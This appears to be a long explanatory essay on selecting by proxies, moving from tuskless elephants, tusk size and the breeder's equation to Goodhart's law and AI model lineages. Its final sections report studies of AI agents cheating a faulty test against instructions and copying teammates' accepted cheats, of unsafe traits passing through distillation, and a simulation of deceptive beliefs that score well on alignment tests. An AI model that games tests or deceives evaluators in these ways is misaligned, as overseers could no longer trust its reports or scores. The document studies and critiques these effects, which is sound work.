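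Under this hypothesis, a tuskless mother has one normal X and one with the variant. She is equally likely to conceive a tusked daughter, a tuskless daughter, a tusked son or a son who will die before birth. Half of her daughters should therefore be tuskless, and two thirds of the calves she bears should be female. A tusked mother doesn't carry the variant, so all her daughters should have tusks. The team checked these predictions against calves whose mothers they could confidently identify, usually because they had seen the calf suckling or staying close to its mother.

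| | Tusked mothers | Tuskless mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters with two tusks | 21 | 19 |
| Daughters with one tusk | 1 | 7 |
| Daughters with no tusks | 1 | 21 |
| Female share of calves, predicted | 50% | 66.7% |
| Female share of calves, observed | 54.2% of 48 | 65.7% of 67 |

Of 70 mother-daughter pairs, 61 match the hypothesis, and eight of the nine exceptions are daughters with one tusk. Some of those daughters may have broken the other tusk, but breakage appears too rare in the team's records to account for them all, so other genes may modify the trait. The ninth exception is a tuskless daughter of a tusked mother. Each cell in a female's body switches off one of her two X chromosomes, and this mother may have carried the variant on the X that most of her cells switched off.

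The evidence that sons die is weaker. The 65.7 per cent is very close to the prediction and differs significantly from an even split (P = 0.027). But the gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups of mothers isn't significant, because with so few calves it could easily arise by chance. The absence of tuskless males supports the idea more strongly than the calf counts.

This kind of inheritance also makes tusklessness decline on its own. Fathers never pass the variant on, and mothers pass it to only half of their daughters, so the share of tuskless females should roughly halve each generation, unless they survive or breed better than tusked ones. That would take it from 50.9 per cent to about 25 per cent among the daughters. The observed fall since the war, to 33 per cent, is no larger than inheritance alone would produce. In Scientific American's *Disturbing Answers to the Mystery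 of Tuskless Female Elephants*, Poole attributes the fall to the natural advantage of having tusks, which may well be real but isn't needed to explain it.

Tusklessness was also common in other parks where elephants were poached. At Ruaha in Tanzania, where poaching was heavy in the 1970s and 1980s, Maron reports that 35 per cent of females over 25 were tuskless, against 13 per cent of those aged five to 25. Michael Kock, a wildlife veterinarian, told Good Morning America that about 60 per cent of the surviving elephants in North Luangwa, Zambia, were tuskless, and that the proportion with tusks returned to normal as the population grew. Kock sees this return to normal as a reason to doubt natural selection, but the Gorongosa hypothesis also predicts that the rise in tusklessness will reverse when poaching stops.

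The 18.5 per cent rate of tusklessness before the war is harder to explain with this hypothesis. A variant that halves in frequency every generation shouldn't be that common unless something, perhaps earlier ivory hunting, had recently favoured it.

### The search for the gene

The team sequenced the genomes of 18 female elephants, 11 of them tuskless, and divided the genome into short stretches. They looked for stretches where tusked and tuskless elephants differed more than usual and where the tuskless group also showed signs of recent selection. Of the 305 stretches that stood out on all four of the team's measures, eight were on the X chromosome, and five of those were around a gene called AMELX.

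AMELX codes for a protein that helps form tooth enamel. Women who lack the part of the X chromosome containing this gene may have small or missing upper lateral incisors, the human teeth that correspond to tusks, and male fetuses with the same deletion usually die. The loss of a neighbouring gene, HCCS, may cause these deaths. Male mice with a deletion in this region survived when researchers supplied a working human copy of HCCS. Tusk loss and male death in elephants could therefore have separate genetic causes that are so close together on the chromosome that mothers pass them on together.

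A second search, across all the chromosomes, identified MEP1a, a gene on chromosome 1 involved in forming dentine, the material of ivory. All seven tuskless females in that analysis had two copies of the same 246 variants in and around the gene. So did one tusked female, which means these variants can't remove tusks by themselves and at most affect what the X-linked variant does.

Campbell-Staton's team did not find the mutation. No small variant anywhere in the genome was present in all the tuskless elephants and absent from all the tusked ones. The region around AMELX contains 23 genes. The role of AMELX in humans and mice is a good reason to suspect that gene in particular, but no experiment has shown that changing it stops a tusk from growing.

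### Elephants that don't fit

Addo Elephant National Park in South Africa is the hardest case for the hypothesis. *Tusklessness in the elephant population of the Addo Elephant National Park* (Whitehouse, 2002) reported that 98 per cent of the park's 174 females were tuskless. If half the daughters of tuskless mothers had tusks, no population could stay at 98 per cent. Anna Whitehouse also said in Mongabay's *In Mozambique, mystery of tuskless elephant points to poaching as the culprit* (2021) that four tusked mothers at Addo had eight daughters, all tuskless, whereas the hypothesis predicts that all eight would have tusks. Campbell-Staton, who has been working with the park on the question, told Mongabay that the genetics there "remains a mystery".

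Selection may not have been the main cause at Addo either. Save the Elephants' *Where female elephants without tusks roam and poachers stay away* recounts how a hunter, P. J. Pretorius, left only eleven elephants alive there in the early twentieth century. At least four of the eight cows were tuskless, and every later elephant in Whitehouse's study descends from that group. Whitehouse attributes the rise in tusklessness to inbreeding and genetic drift. Drift can greatly change how common a trait is in a herd of eleven, but it has much less effect among the 242 elephants counted at Gorongosa.

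*A possible case of congenital tusklessness in a male African elephant* (D'Ammando, Daballen and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent exception, a 13-year-old male in Samburu, northern Kenya, who has apparently never grown tusks. Observers saw him 19 times from the age of 16 months and never found a tusk or a broken stump, and he has the narrow face of a female born tuskless. His mother is also tuskless. Three of her four known calves are male, which would happen about one time in nine if the hypothesis were correct.

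A living tuskless male could mean that the variant doesn't always kill males, or that some elephants lack tusks for a different genetic reason. He could also have inherited two X chromosomes from his mother, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. D'Ammando and colleagues point out that a chromosome test would show whether he had. These exceptions don't change the finding that poaching favoured tuskless females in Gorongosa, but the genetic explanation may apply to only some populations.

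### A cost that poaching did not remove

Poachers chose elephants by their tusks, regardless of whether a female could bear sons. If Campbell-Staton's team is right, a tuskless mother loses a quarter of her pregnancies. With half of the females tuskless, about one pregnancy in eight would fail across the population. Tusklessness protected a female from poachers but came with a defect that wasn't visible, and poaching made both more common. In the terms used for horns, the loss of sons is a correlated response.

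Fanie Pelletier, who also studies the Ram Mountain sheep, told Scientific American that these deaths deepen the decline that poaching began. They reduce the number of males, but their effect on recovery may be smaller than it sounds, because a population's growth depends mainly on how many daughters it produces, and the variant doesn't kill daughters.

Losing tusks also has a more obvious disadvantage. Elephants use them to strip bark and to dig for water and minerals, and the trees they damage or topple create habitat for other species. Van Driessche (2023), in *The Ecological Implications of Body Size*, used satellite collars to follow three tusked and three tuskless females in Gorongosa for up to three years. Both groups preferred woodland, but the tuskless females favoured grassland more than the tusked ones did, perhaps because they can't browse on trees as efficiently. With only three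 animals in each group, the difference could reflect individual habits. The statistical test also overstates the strength of the evidence because it treated monthly estimates from the same six elephants as separate observations.

### Smaller tusks in Kenya

In southern Kenya, poaching was followed by a decline in tusk size. Chiyo, Obanda and Korir (2015), in *Illegal tusk harvest and the decline of tusk size*, compared elephants that officials culled in 1966–1968, before the worst poaching, with elephants measured in 2005–2013. Among those old enough to have lived through the poaching, tusks were 22 per cent shorter in males and 37 per cent shorter in females than in earlier elephants of similar stature. Among elephants born from about 1995 onwards, tusks were 21 per cent shorter in males and 27 per cent shorter in females.

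The team checked some other explanations. Poor food could stunt tusks, but the later elephants grew slightly taller than the earlier ones. The two samples also came partly from different places, so the team compared tusks from the Tsavo area alone. Tusks of a given thickness there had become about 12 per cent shorter in males and 21 per cent shorter in females. The decline is therefore probably real, though the main figures may overstate it for males.

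It is much less clear whether the change is genetic. Chiyo and colleagues had no pedigree, so they compared female family groups and found that tusks were more alike within groups than between them. Relatives share genes, but they also share food and water, which could make their tusks alike too. Chiyo and colleagues call their genetic evidence indirect and the result preliminary.

The size of the decline among the younger elephants is a reason for caution about attributing all of it to inheritance. The heritability of the corresponding teeth is 0.37 in mice, 0.49 in baboons and 0.57 in humans. If elephant tusks are similar, and the surviving parents' tusks were on average about 30 per cent shorter than before, their offspring's should be only 11 to 17 per cent shorter. The observed declines of 21 and 27 per cent imply that something else contributed, such as further poaching, growing conditions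 or differences between the places sampled.

Tusk length, like horn length, varies continuously, and many genes probably each have a small effect on it. When hunters kill the animals with the longest horns or tusks, the survivors still carry a mixture of genes for long and short ones, so average length evolves slowly. But in Gorongosa, whether an elephant has tusks at all seems to depend mostly on a single gene variant. Poachers who spared tuskless females were therefore sparing carriers of that variant, which could become several times more common within the lifetime of the surviving elephants.

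A gene with a large effect is also easier to detect. Researchers needed only counts of daughters and sons to suggest how tusklessness passes from mother to calf, whereas decades of pedigree records at Ram Mountain left some doubt about the role of genetic drift. Chiyo and colleagues say that a definitive answer on tusk length in Kenya will require long-term data on elephants whose parents are known.

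## What does selecting on a proxy do over many rounds?

If a proxy rises and falls with the target and that relation never changes, selecting on the proxy also improves the target, but more slowly than selecting on the target directly. Selecting on a weak proxy wastes most of the effort but does no harm on average. The target can get worse if inherited traits that raise the proxy also lower the target, if the relation breaks down at extreme scores, or if new variants appear that raise only the proxy.

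### The breeder's equation

For a trait that depends on many genes, such as horn length, breeders predict the change from one generation to the next with a short formula:

R = h² × S

R is the response, the change in the average from the parents' generation to their offspring's. S is the selection differential, the average among the animals that become parents minus the average among all animals before selection. The symbol h² stands for heritability, and the square is only a convention.

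Suppose hunting leaves fathers whose horns are on average 3 cm shorter than the male average, while the mothers are a random sample of ewes. The selection differential S, averaged over both parents, is −1.5 cm. With a heritability of 0.4, horns shrink by 0.6 cm a generation.

The response slows as hunting uses up the genetic variation, so the loss after ten generations should be less than 6 cm, which is ten times the loss after one. In simulations by Coulson and colleagues, horns at first shrank fastest when hunters killed every above-average ram. But over 100 generations, horns evolved fastest when hunters killed 75 per cent of those rams, because killing them all used up the variation sooner.

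A similar formula covers traits that nobody selects on. If the selector chooses only on trait X, the correlated response in trait Y is:

R(Y) = r × (σ(Y) ÷ σ(X)) × R(X)

Here r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and each σ is the standard deviation of a trait's breeding values. Take r = 0.9, close to the estimate for ram and ewe horns at Ram Mountain, and suppose that σ for ewes is a quarter of σ for rams. When rams' horns shrink by 0.6 cm, ewes' horns shrink by 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.14 cm, even though hunters ignore ewes' horns. If r were negative, ewes' horns would grow as rams' horns shrank.

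In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold extended the breeder's equation to any number of traits at once:

ΔZ = G P⁻¹ S

ΔZ and S are now lists, with one response and one selection differential for each trait. P is a table of how the animals' traits vary individually and together, and G is the same table for their breeding values. Multiplying S by the inverse of P separates direct selection on a trait from differences that arise only because the trait is correlated with another. Multiplying the result by G gives the part that offspring inherit.

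The difference between P and G matters for proxies because two traits can be positively correlated in the animals even when the genes that raise one lower the other. Suppose a breeder selects only on a proxy that has a heritability of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target, and both traits have a standard deviation of 1. The 0.3 could be the sum of +0.5 from the environment, because well-fed animals do well on both traits, and −0.2 from genes that raise the proxy but lower the target.

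The breeder picks parents that average 1 standard deviation above the mean on the proxy. These parents also average 0.3 above the mean on the target, so the choice looks good. But their offspring average 0.4 above the mean on the proxy and 0.2 below it on the target. If nothing else changes, the chosen parents first fall below the original target average in the third round.

Coulson and colleagues found that a genetic correlation with another trait could slow a trait's response to selection, but could reverse it only slightly, and only where selection was weak. The proxy should therefore generally move in the direction the breeder wants, because the breeder is selecting on it. The target in this example could move either way, depending only on the sign of its genetic covariance with the proxy.

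### Keeping the best of 16

Suppose an AI developer produces 16 candidate models whose scores follow a bell curve, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that model scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the score and the target together follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, the model's expected gain on the target is ρ × 1.77 standard deviations.

| | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.2 |
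|---|---|---|
| Average gain in the proxy (standard deviations) | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Average gain in the target (standard deviations) | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the winner is below average on the target | 11% | 36% |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, the winner is better on average than a candidate picked at random, but the gain is small and producing more candidates hardly increases it. With the weaker proxy, the top scorer among a million candidates gains about 0.97 on the target, less than the 1.06 gained by the top scorer among 16 with the stronger proxy.

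Suppose that each new set of 16 inherits the previous winner's qualities in full and varies around them as much as the last set did. After ten rounds, the proxy has risen by 17.7 standard deviations and the target by 10.6 or 3.5, depending on its correlation with the proxy. The target has never gone down, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of the target will overestimate the target by more each round.

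If part of each score is luck on the day of the test, the next candidates don't inherit that part. With a heritability of 0.4, the proxy would gain only 0.71 per round, by the same equation that applied to horns.

The assumption that candidates keep varying as much as before is generous. A developer who keeps a single winner has no variation left until new candidates differ from it. Keeping a larger group preserves some, but less than there was. Among the top half of a large pool, the variance of the proxy is only 36 per cent of what it was in the whole pool. If v is the share of the variance that remains, the correlation among the survivors is:

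ρ√v ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v)

Within the top half, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.41, and one of 0.2 falls to 0.12. If the developer keeps only the top sixteenth, the same correlations fall to 0.28 and 0.08.

This weakening occurs because the survivors all have high scores, so most of the remaining differences between them are unrelated to the score. An extra point of score still goes with the same gain in the target, on average, as it did before, so the proxy has not broken. When a test no longer predicts which of the leading candidates is better, this effect may be the only cause.

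### When does more selection make the target worse?

Many people would call the fading correlation an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms, only some of which involve any harm to the target.

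Manheim and Garrabrant call the best-of-16 case regressional. The proxy equals the target plus random noise, so choosing a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, and the target is lower than the score suggested. This is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but they point out that the target is still higher than it would have been without selection.

In the extremal form, selection reaches scores at which the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how the gauge's readings relate to wind damage would badly underestimate the damage in a storm.

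Rare faults can have the same effect. Suppose that a score correlates with the target at 0.6, as before, but one candidate in a thousand has a fault that raises its score by 10 standard deviations and lowers its target value by 2. With 16 candidates, a fault turns up less than 2 per cent of the time, and the average gain on the target is still 1.01 standard deviations. With 1,000 candidates, at least one is faulty 63 per cent of the time, and a faulty one then wins, so the overall average for winners is 0.44 standard deviations worse on the target than a random candidate. If the developer had first checked the score against the target on 50 candidates, that sample would have included no faulty ones 95 per cent of the time.

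*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work on how often this should happen. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the target. If they are rarer, more selection keeps helping. As they become relatively more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the target has many aspects that no score captures. They also say that nobody can measure how the errors are distributed. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the distribution is harmful. The proofs they rely on also cover only particular families of distributions.

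Limited resources can make a harmless proxy harmful without any rare faults. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose sum is the true value. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Only happiness is easy to measure, so somebody maximises that.

Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 3, for a total of 6. Happiness can rise to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, bringing the total to 6.58. Any further gain in happiness reduces beauty. The process ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a total of 4.25. In a breeder's terms, the two traits were unrelated until the spare resources ran out, then became negatively correlated.

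The starting point also matters. If both had started at 2, the process would have ended in the same place, but the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses cases like this to criticise a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who argued that pursuing a proxy eventually does harm under a plausible condition. Their theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and its condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level.

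Neth proposes a simpler condition under which maximising the proxy ends in a worse state than the starting one. Something the proxy leaves out must be above its minimum at the start, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. The example that starts at 3 meets this condition, unlike the one that starts at 2. Neth's result covers only where the process ends, so a selector who stops after a few rounds may never reach the harmful part.

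In Manheim and Garrabrant's other two forms, somebody acts on the system as well as choosing within it. In the causal form, the selector's intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats in 1902 by paying a reward for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the reward. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

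Selection can produce something similar without anyone scheming. A new variant that raises only the score will beat variants that raise both the score and the target but raise the score less. By itself, this only stops the target from improving. The target falls if the variant also harms it, or if only continued selection was keeping it from deteriorating.

### Is "proxy failure" one phenomenon?

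John and colleagues think that the rats of Hanoi, inflated exam grades, drug addiction and peacocks' tails are all cases of one phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, but it requires a selector that rewards or keeps others based on a proxy, and a system complex enough that there are ways to raise the proxy without serving the target.

One example from ecology is the Virginia opossum, which can bear more young than it has teats. An observer in 1920 counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. The newborns have to crawl to a teat, and the slow ones die, so speed serves as a proxy for health. But a weak newborn that has put its growth into strong forearms can reach a teat before a healthier one that has grown evenly.

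Their examples from business are similar. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key.

John and colleagues expect selection on a proxy to lead, over many rounds, to an arms race they call the proxy treadmill. Those under selection find an easier way to produce the proxy, and the selector responds by requiring more of it or adding another requirement. They think this explains why human embryos produce enormous amounts of a hormone that imitates one of the mother's own. The mother's body originally used that hormone as a sign of whether an embryo was viable. As embryos produced more of the imitation, mothers came to require more.

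The treadmill has limits because selectors can face selection too. A company that pays for useless keystrokes loses money, and a mother that keeps weak young leaves fewer descendants. John and colleagues therefore expect the worst failures where selectors face little such pressure, as in some public institutions.

The published replies to John and colleagues' paper include some basic objections. Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal includes having attractive sons, so a long tail hasn't failed as a proxy. Pernu wanted to replace the language of goals and agents with control theory, and Bartlett thought the account put too much weight on selection. John and colleagues answered that no single goal is the correct one, and that whether a proxy has failed always depends on which goal an observer assigns to the system.

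That answer is reasonable, but it makes proxy failure rather easy to find, because an observer can always pick a goal that the system serves badly. This is less of a problem when people have stated their goals, as wildlife managers and AI developers often have.

A bigger difficulty is that John and colleagues use "failure" for any divergence between proxy and target, including the best-of-16 case, in which selection on the proxy helps. Neth borrows the term for cases where pursuing the proxy leads to bad outcomes. John and colleagues make a good case that divergence is common in nature and society, but this doesn't show that selecting on proxies usually does harm. They also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to divergence.

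Another reply, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces the problem. New variation would offset what selection uses up, but it would also supply new ways to raise the proxy without improving what it stands for, so the benefit depends on the kind of variation.

### Harm that appears only when conditions change

Selection can also remove something that a population doesn't yet need. Knell and Martínez-Ruiz, in *Selective harvest focused on sexual signal traits can lead to extinction*, simulated this for animals whose males grow ornaments such as antlers. In their model, a male whose genes suit the environment is in better condition and grows a larger ornament. Females tend to choose males with large ornaments, so the best-adapted males father most of the young.

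The environment in the model is a single number, which could stand for temperature. It stays almost constant for the first 150 time steps and then rises by an average of 0.005 per step. This is slow compared with the variation in conditions among individual animals at any one time, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. Knell and Martínez-Ruiz varied how many males hunters took and how strongly hunters preferred large ornaments, and ran the model 80 times for each combination of settings, with 600 steps per run.

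Hunters' preference for large ornaments didn't raise the risk of extinction when the environment only fluctuated at random, even where the fluctuations were large enough to threaten the population. But when the environment changed steadily in one direction, the preference made extinction almost certain for populations that already had a low or medium risk of it. Some populations that could otherwise have coped with the change also died out, especially when hunters took many males.

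The damage came mainly from which males hunters took, not how many. When hunters took a fifth of the males at random, the population coped slightly better with environmental change than it did with no hunting, probably because generations turned over faster. The few males with genes suited to the new conditions have the largest ornaments, and their genes would normally spread fast. Selective hunters shoot those males first, leaving less suited males to mate. Knell told The Wildlife Society that taking even 5 per cent of males in this way can lead to rapid extinction.

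A manager who studied such a population during the stable period would have little reason to worry, because the population's ability to adapt makes no visible difference until conditions change. In the simulations, setting a minimum age for hunted males removed most of the extra risk, because the best-adapted males could then breed before hunters shot them.

These results depend on the model's assumption that a male's ornament is strongly linked to how well his genes suit the environment. The laboratory evidence that Knell and Martínez-Ruiz cite for the benefits of such a link comes entirely from invertebrates. In many hunted mammals, ornaments keep growing with age, and only males in their prime can compete fully for females. Knell and Martínez-Ruiz don't claim that the effect is universal or even typical, and Knell has written that it still needs testing against real data.

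## Does picking AI models by score change later models?

Picking AI models by score can change later models if they inherit the traits that produced the score. Later models often can inherit these traits, because developers copy the weights of earlier models and train new ones on their outputs. But in the best-documented cases where developers relied on a misleading score, training towards the score contributed at least as much to the problem as choosing between finished models. None of these cases shows that selection alone made a lineage of real models worse over several generations.

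*Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, argues that AI development is likely to meet the same three conditions for evolution that biologists apply to sheep. Models differ, later models keep some of the differences, and people copy models that seem useful more often than others. It predicts that, by default, this will produce "selfish" systems, which are good at getting copied rather than at serving people. The rams of Ram Mountain also met all three conditions, but evolution explains less than a fifth of the change in their horns. Meeting the conditions doesn't determine how large the change will be or whether it will be harmful.

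### Where developers choose between whole models

Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives two different models, so developers often train several and keep the best. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists examples. For the smaller tasks, the developers of BERT, an early language model, used several random restarts and kept whichever did best on held-out questions. The developers of RoBERTa, a later version, kept only the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out data, then published its accuracy on the same data. The official example for PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, also keeps the best checkpoint.

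Companies choose again between finished variants of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best score. Companies later make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to release a model, although there may be only one candidate left.

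In evolutionary merging, a program repeatedly combines the weights of a pool of trained models and keeps the combinations that score well. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that such pools stop improving after several generations because their members become similar. Breeders run into the same limit when selection uses up genetic variation.

A variant that a company picks for a leaderboard affects later models only if the company builds something from it, which happens in only some cases.

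### What does a later model inherit?

When a developer fine-tunes a model, the new model starts with an exact copy of the old one's weights, so it inherits the results of all the old model's training. A ram's offspring inherit half his genes and nothing that he learned. Gilestro compares fine-tuning to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which the naturalist Lamarck proposed for animals and biologists later rejected.

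Some model lineages are public. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and can state which earlier model each one comes from. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million such parent-offspring links. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own, so models differ in how many descendants they leave.

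Models from the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent, a pattern that random copying errors wouldn't produce. The comparison covered the labels and descriptions that accompany models, such as their licence, language and task, not the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning software writes some of those descriptions automatically, which may partly explain why siblings look so similar.

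The same records show trends that could arise without selection, though they resemble its effects. About 15 per cent of offspring had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Offspring also listed fewer languages, and their descriptions were about half as long. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits drive these trends. Developers can change a model in the same direction at every step, whereas a ram can't choose to give his sons shorter horns. Because the study measured changes between parents and their own offspring, the trends would appear without selection, even if every model had exactly one descendant.

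A model can also pass traits to later models through training data. In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) studied a coding model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving programming tasks. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but varied its actions less.

A student model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out answers that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose the cat.

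Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. They mostly trained students with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about animals, and a student of a wolf-loving teacher did so in 50.4 per cent. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the student's training data, its figure dropped to 12.9 per cent. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights.

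Other experiments suggest that traits can also pass between unrelated models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a Qwen model to identify itself as GPT and had it generate training data, excluding every form of the name. After training on 100,000 examples, a student model from the unrelated Gemma family ranked GPT first among possible identities for itself. Preferences for animals and plants also passed between the two families, but more weakly.

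*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports something similar for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. After filtering, the actions in the biased teacher's data were less consequential than an ordinary model's. A student that only copied those actions should have become more cautious, but it still picked up the unsafe habits. *Imprinting* (2026) used teachers with different attitudes to harm and kept only their correct answers to science and mathematics questions. It concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour.

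A developer who picks a teacher for its high scores may therefore pass on traits that the scores didn't measure, and reading the data won't necessarily reveal them. Breeders would call this a correlated response. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary development, because researchers deliberately gave the teachers in these experiments their traits.

Later models also inherit training methods. OpenAI tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them in a single ChatGPT update. An adjustment that scores well can remain in use after the company has discarded the model it was tested on.

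### Losses without selection

A lineage can also lose abilities when nobody selects anything. If each model learns only from a sample of its predecessor's output, rare items sometimes miss the sample and disappear for good. Gilestro shows that the simplest version of this process follows the formula for genetic drift:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

H is diversity, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ; n is the number of items each model learns from; and t is the number of generations. With 200 items per generation, diversity falls by about 39 per cent in 100 generations.

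Real data can stop the decline. If each generation's data includes m real examples, and these are a small minority, diversity settles at about 2m ÷ (2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however large the rest of the sample is. Capturing rare items takes far more real examples, about 10,000 per generation for a good chance of seeing something that occurs once in 10,000.

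Real networks don't match the formula exactly, but they show the same loss. Gilestro trained an image generator on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each successor on the previous model's images. After 15 generations, the model drew only one kind. When a tenth of the training data was genuine, the model still drew all 30. Before attributing a loss in a model lineage to selection, researchers have to rule out drift, as the biologists at Ram Mountain tried to do.

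### Cheating that spreads between agents

A habit can also spread between models when neither is descended from the other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem was wrong, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade agents to get around it. An agent could fail honestly, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

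Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of these, 44 per cent cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96 per cent when it contained one. For the older GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

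Vaid thinks agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the experiments support this, because agents copied the same code less often when it lacked the label. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

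No weights changed in these experiments, so the spread of cheating resembles animals learning from one another more than evolution. Agents also cheated less once they could no longer see the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. Of the fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes, 39 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from a single planted cheater to 30 per cent of agents, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

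A later model would inherit the copied cheats if a developer trained it on such records. Keeping only the accepted work wouldn't help, because the faulty test accepts the cheats. Vaid regards it as an open question whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

### Eicher's simulation of deceptive beliefs

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated how repeated selection changes a population of models that receive no training. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, a value (how much good it does in the world) and a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test). A belief with a negative value and a positive signal counts as deceptive.

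In the simplest version, value and signal follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is then:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

That is 25 per cent when the test has nothing to do with value, and still 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8.

Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs. The model's score, F, is the average signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly the questions activate them. Models then become parents by lottery, with chances that are proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection, and that don't depend on value. If one model scores 0.1 higher than another, its chance of becoming a parent is 1.1 times as high when β is 1, and 4.5 times as high when β is 15. Offspring are exact copies, except in versions with mutation, where random beliefs from the whole pool replace some of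 theirs.

The correlation between signal and value, ρ, mattered most. As ρ went from 0 to 1, the average final value rose from about zero to 0.40, and the deceptive share fell from 35 per cent to zero. Final scores hardly differed, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told the good populations from the bad ones. Stronger selection mostly brought a population to its final state sooner, and final value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 at every strength.

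Later versions draw beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high value and a high signal, neutral ones are low on both, and deceptive ones have negative value but a high signal. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the starting pool, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 per cent of the final population, which Eicher finds troubling. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 10 per cent covers only the deceptive cluster, while the 32 per cent covers every belief with negative value and a positive signal. Many of those come from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero.

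If the other two clusters are equally common, and value and signal vary independently within each cluster with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then by a rough calculation about a quarter of the starting beliefs would already meet the wider definition. Selection would then have raised the deceptive share from roughly 25 to 32 per cent, a much smaller increase than a tripling.

Without mutation, selection strength again made little difference, and value ended between −0.05 and −0.08. Under strong selection, mutation raised the final score by more than a third, from 0.70 to 0.96, because it kept supplying beliefs with higher signals. Value did not improve, ending at −0.08. Eicher argues that mutation lets selection favour deceptive beliefs, but these results don't clearly show that, because value was about as low without mutation.

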